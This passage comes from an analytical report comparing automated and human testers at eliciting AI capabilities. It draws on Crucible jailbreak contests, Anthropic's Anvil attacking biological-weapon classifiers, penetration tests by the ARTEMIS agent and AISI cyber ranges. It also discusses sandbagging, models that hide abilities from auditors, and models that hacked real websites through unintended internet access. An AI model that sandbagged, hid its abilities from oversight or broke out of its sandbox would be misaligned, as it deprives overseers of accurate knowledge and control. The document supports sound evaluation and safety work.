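If a model cannot deceive its testers, they have less reason to worry that it is sandbagging on its own initiative. Anthropic makes a version of this argument in its August 2026 Risk Report, claiming that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the report covers Mythos 5 and Model 2, an internal system that Anthropic has no plans to release.

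The evidence comes from tests of the skills such a model would need. Anthropic found its models poor at reasoning without writing it down, at leaving things out of their written reasoning, at disguising their actions, and at choosing when to misbehave. Much of the rest of the report depends on this claim, because if the models could not have misbehaved secretly, the lack of any observed severe misbehaviour is good evidence that there was none.

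Anthropic acknowledges that it may have misjudged these abilities, that many of its other claims would fail if it had, and that sandbagging is inherently hard to detect. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of the document, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the claim is probably true for now, but that a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise the tests and underperform on them. Mowshowitz also doubts that Anthropic would notice. In one of its evaluations, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents, which Anthropic discovered only in a later review.

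The objection that models may recognise tests is hard to answer from test results alone. But it requires a model that is already good at hiding things and has hidden that skill too, which is less likely than a model that isn't good at hiding things. I expect this counterargument to weaken as models improve.

Anthropic's evidence also concerns models that choose to underperform, which Cedar did not do. Anthropic considers deliberate engineering separately and rates the risk as low, partly because few people would have a motive. But a government that wants to keep a forbidden capability has a motive, and a company might too. Greenblatt and colleagues raise the possibility that AI developers could hide their models' abilities from auditors, much as Volkswagen hid its cars' high emissions. Password-locked models are a fairly good imitation of what such a government or company might build, and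 fine-tuning on one good example unlocks most of them. But Le and colleagues' circuit-broken model resisted fine-tuning, so inspectors could not rely on that technique against a developer who had prepared for it.

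## Automated testers and people set against the same target

The most direct way to compare automated testers with people is to give both the same target and see who gets further. In some contests the target is a language model whose protections the testers try to break, and in others it is a computer network. None of the main contests so far has had an AI agent and an expert red team try to draw a dangerous ability out of the same model with its safeguards off, which would measure the gap G directly.

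### Breaking a model's protections

The largest dataset comes from Crucible, a free website where people practise attacking AI systems. In a typical challenge, a language model has been told to keep a secret, and the user wins by extracting it. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges over 400 days. They counted a challenge as solved for a user however many attempts it took. Users who automated at least part of the work solved 69.5% of the challenges they tried, compared with 47.6% for those who worked by hand.

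Automation here means the user wrote a program to send the prompts. A person still planned the attack, so the study compares people who used scripts with people who didn't. The researchers inferred who had used scripts from the pattern and content of the requests, and think they probably mislabelled some manual work as automated.

Users also chose their own method, and they automated in only about 5% of the pairs. People who write a program for a game on a free website are probably more skilled and patient than the average user, and 41% of all users never solved anything. The users who automated don't seem to have picked easier challenges, though. If they had only matched the manual success rate on each challenge they tried, their overall rate would have been about 48%, according to a rough calculation from the study's figures, which is almost the same as the manual average.

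Persistence probably explains some of the difference. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8. In one automated session, the script failed 613 times before it succeeded. The labelling contributes to this gap, because the researchers began by labelling sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual. Someone who lost interest after five prompts therefore counts as a manual failure. An inspectorate would still value persistence, which software supplies easily, but these figures don't establish that automated testers have better ideas.

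When people succeeded by hand, they were faster than automation. Mulla and colleagues put the advantage at about five times, although their median times, 1.5 minutes by hand and 11.6 with automation, imply nearly eight. They warn that few users would write a program for a problem they could solve in five minutes, so the quick successes are mostly manual. They recommend that people come up with the ideas and software try the variations. Users who mixed the two methods solved 63.1% of their challenges, compared with 76.9% for those who only automated. Some of the mixed group may have turned to scripts because they had already failed by hand, so the lower rate isn't good evidence against the recommendation.

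Anthropic has since compared people with an actual AI agent. In February 2026 it set a public goal, recorded in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, of building an internal method at least as good as all the participants combined in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders who find weaknesses. The targets were classifiers, the filters that stop its models from helping with biological weapons.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* compares an automated system, Anvil, with bounty participants on the same eight questions and three generations of classifiers, for 24 pairings of question and classifier. Anvil found a more serious weakness than the best human submission in 23 pairings and tied in the other. Anvil took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

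Luck is an unlikely explanation, even if the three generations of classifiers are so similar that there are only eight separate comparisons. Anvil had to beat the best submission, not the average one, but the best may not have been very good. *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 on Anthropic's account of the system, describes one bounty in which participants spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a severe weakness for only one of the eight questions, with lesser ones for three more. If the other bounties went the same way, Anvil could have won many of the pairings with any finding at all.

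People found a wider range of approaches than Anvil did. Claude sorted samples of both sides' attempts into 54 families of approach, of which people had found 48 and Anvil 36. Anvil had the higher average score in 21 of the 30 families that both found. The 6 families that only Anvil found had a median score of 0.65, compared with 0.38 for the 18 that only people found.

A company that wants to find its worst weakness before a release would reasonably prefer Anvil. An inspectorate that wants to know whether it has missed something should worry more about the 18 families, a third of the total, even if many of them weren't very effective. But the counts are uncertain, because a family absent from a sample may still be in the full record, and a different sorting might have produced 30 families or 100. The counts are therefore also a shaky basis for estimating what both sides missed.

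### Attacking a network

AI agents have competed with people in hacking contests since at least 2025. Axios' *Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers* (2025) reports that Claude solved 16 of 20 challenges in the first 20 minutes of one contest and climbed to fourth place. In another, five of the eight AI teams completed 19 of the 20 challenges, while 12% of human teams completed all 20. These last two figures aren't directly comparable because they count teams that completed different numbers of challenges. Anthropic notes that even a contest lasting several days leaves too little time to improve a model. Staff can try new prompts during the contest, so the score reflects hurried elicitation.

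The best comparison on a real network is *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025). In penetration testing, a client asks someone to attack its systems and report the flaws. The researchers recruited ten professionals to attack a university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines. Each was paid $2,000 and worked for up to ten hours. The researchers also ran six existing agents and their own scaffold, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model starts other agents, writes instructions for them and sends their findings to a checker. They ran two versions of ARTEMIS for 16 hours each but counted only the first ten hours.

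A participant's total score is the sum of technical complexity and severity over all valid findings. Severity ranges from 1 point for a trivial flaw to 8 for a critical one. Technical complexity is the difficulty of finding the flaw plus the difficulty of exploiting it. If the participant confirmed the flaw without exploiting it, technical complexity is instead the difficulty of finding it minus a fifth of the difficulty of exploiting it. Suppose a critical flaw has a difficulty of 4 to find and 5 to exploit (invented values). A participant who exploits it gets 4 + 5 + 8 = 17 points, and one who only confirms it gets 4 − 1 + 8 = 11.

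| Place out of 15 | Participant | Submissions | Valid | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS with several models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| 3 | Second-best professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS with GPT-5 only | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| 15 | CyAgent, an earlier research scaffold, with GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

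The better version of ARTEMIS came second, with nine valid findings, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. Its rank doesn't depend much on the scoring formula, since it would still have come second on severity alone, and third on complexity alone or on the number of valid findings.

Its price is easy to misread. The study's summary says that certain versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. The $18 version is the one that came seventh, and nearly half of its submissions were wrong. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, about the same as the professional wage. (The professionals in the study were more expensive than that, since $2,000 for ten hours is $200 an hour.)

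ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals individually, but their pooled findings also came to 49 different valid flaws, more than five times as many as ARTEMIS found, though in ten times the hours. Apart from two flaws that most of them found, nearly every flaw was found by only one or two people. Ten runs of ARTEMIS might have found more too, but the researchers ran each version only once.

The two sides also missed different things. Eight of the ten professionals took control of a Windows machine through a graphical interface that ARTEMIS couldn't use properly. The professionals gave up on an older server that modern browsers wouldn't load, but both versions of ARTEMIS got in from the command line.

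Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a normal penetration test lasts one to two weeks, and that the university's IT staff knew about the exercise and let through actions they would usually have blocked. The best professional had also studied the network before the timed test began. The study included ten people, too few for statistical tests. Its models are more than a year old, so the ranking probably understates what agents can do today.

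The contest also measured skill at hacking, so it can't show whether ARTEMIS would be any good at testing another model.

### What the scaffold added

The same study does offer evidence about elicitation, because it ran GPT-5 in several agent scaffolds. GPT-5 scored 19.4 in CyAgent, 38.6 in Codex and 53.2 in ARTEMIS. In MAPTA, another existing scaffold, it refused the task and scored zero. A tester who had tried only CyAgent would have ranked GPT-5 below every professional, while in ARTEMIS it beat half of them. People designed ARTEMIS, so this is evidence of what skilled human elicitation can add. It doesn't show how much an automated tester would have added by building the scaffold itself.

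The gap almost disappeared on easier tasks. On Cybench, a standard set of hacking exercises, GPT-5 solved 48.6% with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with CyAgent, and Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to chance. They think ARTEMIS helps a model plan and keep going in a large, messy network but doesn't add to its knowledge of security. A contest between automated and human testers on short exercises could therefore end in a draw even if one side were much better at building scaffolds for long ones.

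The researchers also took four flaws that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed, and gave the GPT-5 version hints at five levels of detail, with up to two hours at each level. It found every flaw at least once, but found one only with the most detailed hint. The model could carry out these attacks but often failed to identify where to look. An expert might draw out this kind of ability with a remark such as "check the login page". But the people who wrote the hints already knew the answers, and a detailed enough hint supplies part of the ability, as the pasted dictionary would in Greenblatt and colleagues' example.

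### Where the human work goes

*Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which AISI used frontier models to attack a working copy of its research platform, with the same defences but no real data. The attacker began with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other people's files or passwords. Staff tried three methods, each taking more human time to set up than the one before.

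They began by asking a commercial coding agent to review the platform's source code. This produced the most reports of serious flaws, but many were exaggerated or impossible to exploit, and some concerned deliberate design choices. Only the most experienced engineers could sort the reports, and this method took the most human time even though it was the quickest to start.

For the next method, staff built an autonomous agent that attacked the live copy. For the last method, a security researcher directed a model, approved each action and followed up the best leads by hand. Both methods found the same important flaw, which let an ordinary user reach other users' data through a chain of five steps. AISI's engineers could follow the chain but doubted that a routine review would have found it. One model found it for less than £150 in tokens.

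AISI concludes that the methods with more human investment gave more conclusive results. This is best read as meaning that human work helps when it gives the agent a real system to test its ideas on. An agent that only reads code can't check whether an attack works, so a person has to do it afterwards. The results don't show that people outperform AI, because no group worked without it. In the autonomous method, the human work consisted of building the test beforehand, and on the most important finding the agent did as well as the researcher who approved every step.

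The same would probably apply to an inspectorate. If its automated testers can confirm their own successes, a few specialists can oversee many runs. If they can't, the specialists will spend their time reading false alarms. Almost one in five submissions from the better version of ARTEMIS was false, even though that version had a checker.

### Hours, money and requests

The contests measure effort in different units. Anvil's 24 to 48 hours are elapsed time, during which many copies of the software can run at once, while the bounty's 430 hours are human work. Anvil's figure also leaves out the work of developing it, for which Anthropic had about eight months between setting the goal and completing it. That work matters less with each further model that Anvil tests, but an inspectorate that had to build its own system would have to do all of it.

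Counting requests to the target avoids some of this. In Crucible, automated sessions had a success rate about one and a half times that of manual ones but used about 59 times as many requests, so people may well have done better with the same number of requests. Anvil did better than people by this measure too. 智东西 reports that in a contest over the protections that keep a model's private reasoning hidden, Anvil found its first substantial leak after 435 requests, while human experts needed about 102,200.

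Anvil was much faster than the experts and covered more tasks, but the worst leaks it found were about as severe as theirs. A regulator who wants to know how bad a model's worst failure could be might therefore see no advantage in automation, while a developer with two days before a release would see a large one. On biology, by contrast, Anvil also found worse weaknesses than the experts did.

Pay also affects how hard people try. A bounty participant who finds nothing usually earns nothing, so it makes sense to give up early on a hard question. The professionals in the ARTEMIS study received a flat fee, which gave them no financial reason to stop early or to keep looking for more flaws. A salaried expert red team with a month to work and a duty to report might do better than both groups.

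### Who keeps the score

Anthropic chose the questions in the bounty, built Anvil and judged the results. It had announced the goal in advance, which makes it harder to pick a flattering comparison afterwards, but the test was whether its internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate", which leaves a lot to judgement. Anthropic also had an interest in a favourable answer, since it could then remove the goal from its roadmap as complete.

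A second contest, on cyberattacks, shows how much the scoring rule can matter. Outside expert teams tried 22 of 24 combinations of task and protected model, and reported success in 11. Anthropic examined the records and disallowed nine of these under its own strict definition of success. By that definition, Anvil succeeded in all 24, taking between half an hour and three and a half hours to first succeed in each. The definition may be sensible for measuring the protections, but a real attacker doesn't have to meet it. Anvil did better by either count, 24 to 11 or 24 to 2, but the experts look much stronger under the first.

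The ARTEMIS researchers also scored a contest that included their own system, and their formula gives more weight to technical difficulty than penetration testers usually do. They published every participant's results in enough detail for others to rank them differently, which is a good remedy. Anthropic could similarly let an outside panel grade both sides' findings without knowing which were Anvil's.

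The choice of human opponents raises a related problem. Volunteers on a website, bounty hunters and ten professionals who answered a call for participants are very different samples, and none necessarily includes the best people in the field. Contests on research tasks have the same problem. In one, reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), 28 experienced researchers had up to eight hours. When a developer reports that its system beat human experts, readers need to know how the developer recruited them and what they had to work with.

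### From protections to capabilities

Crucible and the Anvil contests tested safeguards, which takes some of the same skills as eliciting capabilities. Both tasks involve sending a model many inputs, studying the replies and adjusting, so a tester that can't keep track of what it has tried will be bad at both.

The main difference between getting past a filter and finding out what a model can do is the feedback. A filter either blocks a request or lets it through, and the tester knows within seconds, which suits software that can try thousands of variations. A tester who wants to know whether a model can plan a difficult experiment gets a long answer that may be wrong in ways only a specialist would notice. Anvil's results on biological questions are therefore weak evidence that it could get the best biological work out of a model with no safeguards.

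Its cyber tests come closer, because the protected model had to carry out an entire attack in a simulated setting and a checker could confirm the result. At similar budgets, Anvil got models to complete 118 of 124 tasks, compared with 75 for Anthropic's previous best automated system. The gap between these two testers from the same company is large, so people who beat one automated system may lose to a newer one a few months later.

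Anthropic also ran some of these tests with the safeguards off. Most tasks took between 100 and 1,000 messages, compared with 1,000 to 10,000 with the safeguards on. The difference roughly shows how much effort goes into getting past the protections and how much into the task itself. Testing human experts on the same tasks with the safeguards off would be informative. If Anvil's lead shrank, much of its advantage would lie in getting past the protections. Some of the ability may also come from the model sending the messages, as it did from the builders in Qian and colleagues' puzzle experiment.

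### A contest that would measure the gap

A better contest would give an automated tester and an expert red team the same safeguards-off model, the same private tasks and the same permission to fine-tune. Outsiders would grade the results without knowing which side had produced them. Both sides would report their best scores and total spending after a day, a week and a month, to show whether the experts overtake the automated tester as effort grows.

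The comparison would need a fair number of tasks. In the invented 40-task example above, the experts succeeded on eight tasks where the automated tester failed, and the automated tester succeeded on two where the experts failed. If the two sides were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 11% of the time. With 80 tasks and the same proportions, the figure falls to about 1%.

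The organisers would also have to decide whether the experts may use AI. Crucible's manual users typed their own prompts, and the organisers could require that, but skilled testers now routinely work with agents. An inspectorate choosing how to spend its budget would learn more by comparing an agent working alone with experts who have the same agent. AISI's cloud exercise came close to this comparison, and the expert's version and the autonomous one found the same main flaw.

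## Cyber tests on simulated networks and the effect of added effort

Some of the clearest cases of testers raising a model's score without retraining it come from hacking tests. In 2024 the gains came mostly from better tools and prompts. By 2026 they came mostly from letting agents run longer, and in December AISI reported that two models had broken into its hardest simulated network in every run they completed.

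### How later testers raised the early scores

When Meta published CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests, in April 2024, models did badly on its hacking tasks. Two months later Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, gave models roughly the tools a human researcher would have: a way to browse the code, a Python interpreter and a debugger. Barnett and Thiergart cite this scaffold, called Project Naptime.

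Something similar happened with InterCode-CTF, a set of high-school-level hacking exercises. CTF stands for "capture the flag", a contest in which hackers prove they have succeeded by retrieving hidden text. A Google DeepMind team reported a score of 29% in 2024, and another group later reached 72%. In December 2024, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI hacking, reached 95% with what it called a plain agent design.

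| Test | Earlier score | Later score | What the later team used |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberSecEval 2, buffer overflows | 5% | 100% | Naptime's tools and repeated attempts |
| CyberSecEval 2, advanced memory corruption | 24% | 76% | The same |
| InterCode-CTF | 29%, then 72% | 95% | Prompting, tools and repeated attempts |

Of these results, the buffer overflow one isolates the effect of added effort best, because both tests used GPT-4 Turbo. The model's single-attempt score suggests that the tools account for about two-thirds of the improvement and repeated attempts for the rest. The InterCode-CTF teams used different models, so part of the rise in their scores comes from better models. Newer models have long since surpassed all of these scores, and the figures are now useful only for showing how wrong a first score can be.

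The changes were all fairly ordinary. A debugger is an obvious tool for hacking, and the first testers presumably knew about debuggers, but they were building tests for many models at once and had little reason to spend weeks on any one model. An automated tester that tried every standard tool would probably have found most of these gains.

In 2025 Palisade tried crowdsourced elicitation, in which organisers offer prizes to outside teams for getting the best performance out of AI. AI teams entered two hacking contests alongside people. The best AI teams finished in the top 5% of one contest and the top 10% of the other, for a total of $7,500 in prizes. Palisade estimated that the agents could reliably solve challenges that took the median human participant up to an hour.

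That is a low price for ideas from so many people, and an inspectorate with few specialists could buy expertise this way. But the percentiles depend on who entered, and open contests attract many beginners. The method also suits public models and harmless puzzles better than a confidential version of a model with its safeguards off, which few developers would give to a crowd.

Gains from better scaffolds may have shrunk since. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared the best outside scaffolds with a minimal one on a standard set of software-engineering tasks. The advantage peaked in late 2024, when good scaffolding raised the average success rate by almost 40%, and AISI's later tests showed signs that the gap was narrowing. AISI couldn't tell whether scaffolds had begun to matter less, the tasks had become too easy, or scaffold builders had not yet caught up with the newest models. ARTEMIS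 nearly tripled GPT-5's score on a real network compared with an older scaffold, which is a reason to doubt that scaffolds had stopped mattering by late 2025.

### Scores at larger token budgets

Most tests stop an agent after a fixed number of tokens or steps. The limit used to make little difference, because agents lost track of what they had done and a longer run mostly cost more. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes a change with models from around November 2025. AISI and Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking ability, each reran some of their private tasks with much higher limits. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, or steps of the agent's loop.

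Older models improved too but levelled off sooner. The newer ones benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times what testers usually allow. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as failures.

AISI's success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget. If S is the success rate and T the number of tokens,

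S(T) ≈ a + b log₂ T,

so every doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points, b. AISI gives the illustration of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. That is 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 points for each. Reaching 50% at the same rate would take another 3.7 doublings, or roughly 650 million tokens. The formula obviously can't hold forever, since no success rate exceeds 100%, and it gives no warning of where a particular model will level off.

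The token budget also changes how quickly models seem to improve. AISI measures a model's 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model has an 80% chance of completing. For the best models in its mid-2026 study, the horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. Among models from the preceding year, the trend in the horizon was about 60% steeper at the higher budget. AISI had used the lower budget for its earlier estimate that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months.

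The 14-hour figure needs some caution because it is an extrapolation. AISI says the longest of its narrow cyber tasks is 12 hours. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later solved nearly all of the longest tasks even with 2.5 million tokens, so the set could no longer show how the models' reliability falls on longer work or how much a larger budget would help them.

Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed token limit hides the most serious abilities first. For each of 289 cyber and software tasks, AISI looked for the successful run that used the fewest tokens. The tokens required grew roughly as a power of the time a human needs, with an exponent between 0.7 and 1. An exponent of 1 means that a task sixty times as long needs sixty times as many tokens. AISI's rounded examples, thousands of tokens for a minute's work and millions for an hour's, imply a much steeper rise, so the relationship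 is a rough guide at best.

More tokens don't help every model on every task. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the task set. Some of these drops are probably due to chance. But when an older model can do a task and its more capable successor can't, a bad prompt or a poorly designed tool is a plausible cause, so these are good tasks to give to an expert.

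A large token budget also requires a scaffold that can use it. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, far less than a run of 50 million tokens. AISI therefore gave its agents a compaction tool, which let them keep track of more of their history within that limit. AISI couldn't say exactly how much of the gain came from the scaffold rather than the models. But models with the same kind of scaffold differed in how well they used the extra tokens, so the scaffold can't be the whole explanation.

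### What a longer test costs

At the 50-million-token limit, AISI's average run cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. Irregular's hardest challenges cost nearly $100 each. At AISI's average, ten tries at each of 80 tasks would cost around $8,000, which is less than many organisations would pay a specialist for a month. The cost grows with the number of models and the length of the tasks, but it's still a small obstacle compared with hiring.

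Irregular proposes choosing a budget by cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If the budget is very low, almost no attempts succeed, so each success is expensive. If it is very high, the tester pays to continue long runs after the agent has made a fatal mistake. Cost per success is lowest somewhere in between, as in this invented example.

| Token limit | Average cost of an attempt | Success rate | Cost per success |
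|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | $1 | 5% | $20 |
| 10 million | $3 | 20% | $15 |
| 50 million | $10 | 30% | $33 |

AISI and Irregular suggest that testers look for this minimum to get a good estimate without overspending. That seems right for estimating what an attack would cost a criminal, but it's a poor stopping point for finding the most a model can do. In the example, the minimum falls at 10 million tokens, where the success rate is still rising. A government determined to get into a particular network would willingly pay $33 instead of $15.

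### The Last Ones

A cyber range tests whether an agent can carry out a whole attack, which short exercises don't. AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a small, weakly defended company network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. No model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, in April 2026. According to the news report *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, the original version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts and a later version in 6. The later version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

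Ten attempts are enough to show that a model can do something, but not to rank models with much confidence. If both versions of Mythos Preview had been equally good, they would still differ by 3 or more successes about a quarter of the time.

### Zero Energy

AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's authority on computer security. The hardest so far is Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security firm, and the NCSC helped review the design. Designing, building and securing it took five months, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

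The designers left a weak path for models to find in earlier ranges, but not in Zero Energy. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the purpose was to test whether a model can find and exploit a way in by itself. The agents' objective was to gain administrator control of the research part of the network, and they received no instructions on how to do so.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
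|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra has 11 completed runs because an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). If that run is counted as a failure, the model's success rate is 92%. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, which would have less than a 5% chance of happening if its true success rate under these conditions were below about 78%.

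The result surprised the test's builders. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the models "blew through" it the first time and that "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The builders had specialist help, a government review and direct knowledge of earlier models, and they still overestimated how long the network would hold. This should lower confidence in expert opinions that a model can't do something, at least in hacking.

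The token budget affected the results here too. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives the median for GPT-6.2 Astra as 73.1 million tokens, so at least half of its successful runs used more than the 50 million tokens that AISI had allowed in its earlier study. Under that limit, the model would have succeeded in at most 6 of 12 runs, unless the limit had led it to use fewer tokens. The $50 run used about 22 million tokens, assuming the same price per token as the median run. A tester who kept to 2.5 million tokens would very probably have reported that the model couldn't complete the test.

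### The conditions of the test

AISI attached several conditions to the result. Most of them made the task easier than attacking a well-run company would be, but not all.

| Condition | Likely effect on the result |
|---|---|
| AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards | Shows what the models can do, but not what the public could get from them |
| Security software ran automatically, but no person or AI responded to alarms | Easier than a defended network |
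| A configuration mistake gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended | Easier, because they could skip an early stage |
| AISI turned off one set of Windows protections that didn't work well in the simulation | Easier |
| The systems lacked updates from September 2026 onwards | Easier than a fully updated network |
| The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or old clutter | Uncertain |
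| No person steered the agents, and AISI could have used better scaffolds or larger budgets | The models might do better |

The lack of defenders is probably the most important of these. The median run lasted over 15 hours, and a security team that noticed something odd in the second hour could have shut the attacker out. The configuration mistake is harder to judge because the models skipped the stage of getting in from outside. The 23 successes therefore don't show whether the models could have managed that stage, and AISI would have to fix the fault and rerun the test to find out.

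Clutter such as old machines and forgotten accounts could make a real company's network harder to understand but also easier to break into. Zero Energy follows better security practice than many real organisations, so some of them would be easier to attack than the simulation.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the result as evidence of a rapid advance since April. Constantin reports that AISI also thinks the result supports OpenAI's view that both models meet the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking. Under OpenAI's definition, a model meets that threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from only a high-level goal.

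Zero Energy bears mainly on the second definition, since the agents had only a goal and worked out the rest. It is debatable whether the target counts as hardened, given the missing protections and the extra access. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Both findings can be right if Irregular's targets were better protected than AISI's. The findings could also differ because the testers put in different amounts of effort, so a regulator would need to know how much effort each used before treating Irregular's failures as the limit of what the model can do.

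Irregular's scores also show how much the choice of test can matter. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol 94% on its short exercises in attacking networks, and 100% and 85% on those in finding and exploiting flaws. These modest gaps did not predict the result on Zero Energy, where one of the two models always succeeded and the other never did. Such a wide gap is to be expected when a task needs many steps in a row, because a model that succeeds at each step 94% of the time completes 30 independent steps only about 16% of the time.

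### What experts can add to a test that a model always passes

When an agent with no human help succeeds in every run, S(A, e) is already 100%, so an expert red team can't raise the score and the gap G can't be positive. An inspectorate therefore couldn't tell from a tie on Zero Energy whether an automated tester is better or worse than the best hackers in the world at drawing out ability.

Experts could still make the attack cheaper or faster. Both Astra models always succeeded, but they differed clearly in time and cost, and a rule could be based on those differences. An attack that takes five hours and $50 is a different threat from one that takes two days and several hundred dollars, because many more people can afford to repeat it.

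When an agent succeeds some of the time, repeated attempts can make up for much of its lack of skill. A model that completes The Last Ones in 30% of its attempts has a 76% chance of at least one success in four tries and a 97% chance in ten, if the tries are independent. A tester can use software to run all ten overnight, whereas a human attacker with one target might be noticed before the tenth try.

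Experts can help most on tasks where the agent always fails. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy show only that it didn't succeed with this scaffold, this budget and no human guidance. Irregular's scores suggest that the model had most of the individual skills. It may have struggled to plan a long attack, in which case a few hints from an expert might have been enough, as hints were for GPT-5 on the flaws that ARTEMIS had missed. Or it may have been unable to do the kind of original research that AISI saw in the Astra models but in none of its earlier range tests. An expert could make up for that only by doing the research for the model.

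AISI could find out whether the model lacked the ability by giving specialists GPT-5.6 Sol, the same network and the same token budget, and recording every remark they made to the model. If "look at this part of the network again" were enough for it to succeed, the automated test had missed an ability the model already had. If the specialists had to explain the attack, the model did lack the ability. AISI also didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker, which would complement this experiment.

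### Building the next range

Most of the expert work on Zero Energy went into building the network. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs took place between 10 and 13 November and cost about $2,000 in total at the median price. Designing the test took five months, which is roughly AISI's earlier estimate of how long the models' time horizon takes to double. A team building a range just beyond the abilities of current models can therefore expect models to have caught up by the time it opens.

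AI agents could help build ranges more quickly, but a model-designed range may contain only the kinds of weakness that the model can already recognize. Outside reviewers would still have to check it. They would also have to read the records of successful runs, because a count of 23 successes doesn't show that a router was misconfigured.

The obvious next step is to add defenders. Irregular tested evasion, the related skill of avoiding detection, and found almost no progress from GPT-5.6 Sol (51%) to GPT-6 Astra (52%). An active defence might therefore lower the success rate enough for experts and automated testers to differ again. It would also make testing much more expensive. Having two people watch all twelve 15.4-hour runs would take about 370 hours of skilled work, compared with $2,000 for the attacker's tokens. AI defenders would cost less, but the test would then measure how well one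 model evades another, and a person watching the same network might notice different things.

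## Biology: automated tests and trials with people

On Zero Energy, software could confirm at once that an agent had taken over the network. Such immediate checks are rarely possible in biology. A model's advice about growing a virus may look right to a specialist and still fail in the laboratory, and it can take weeks to find out. Nobody should try the most dangerous work just to check an answer.

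Testers therefore use automated tests and uplift trials as substitutes. In an automated test, the model answers questions or does work that a computer can mark, including simulated laboratory work. In an uplift trial, people attempt a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task, some with the model's help and some without. An automated test takes hours or days but can miss what happens when a person acts on the model's advice. A trial includes the person and the laboratory, but takes months, and its result depends heavily on who took part.

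### Three weeks of automated testing

SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, examined one of OpenAI's models before its release. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the testers received access on 26 October, sent preliminary findings four days later and delivered the final report on 13 November. They ran five sets of expert-level questions, two tests of the model as an agent and a test of its refusals. SecureBio's virologists also questioned the model by hand.

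The model scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions on which the expert baseline is 21.6%. It scored about the same on a newer version that makes shortcuts harder, so shortcuts probably don't explain much of its lead. These scores leave out questions the model refused, which keeps refusals from being mistaken for a lack of knowledge but assumes the refused questions were about as hard as the others. OpenAI also supplied a version of the model without biological safeguards, which largely avoids this problem.

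With the outer filters off, an early version of the model refused only 2.1% of requests for help evading DNA suppliers' checks on orders, although OpenAI's earlier test versions had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request. The automated test's speed was useful because a trial with people would have found the fault long after the release.

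A correct answer to an expert's question doesn't show that a beginner would have known to ask it. Liu, Ho and colleagues write in *LifeSciBench* that most biology tests consist of narrow questions about knowledge, while real research is often ambiguous. Their test has 750 tasks written by experts.

### The Active Site trial

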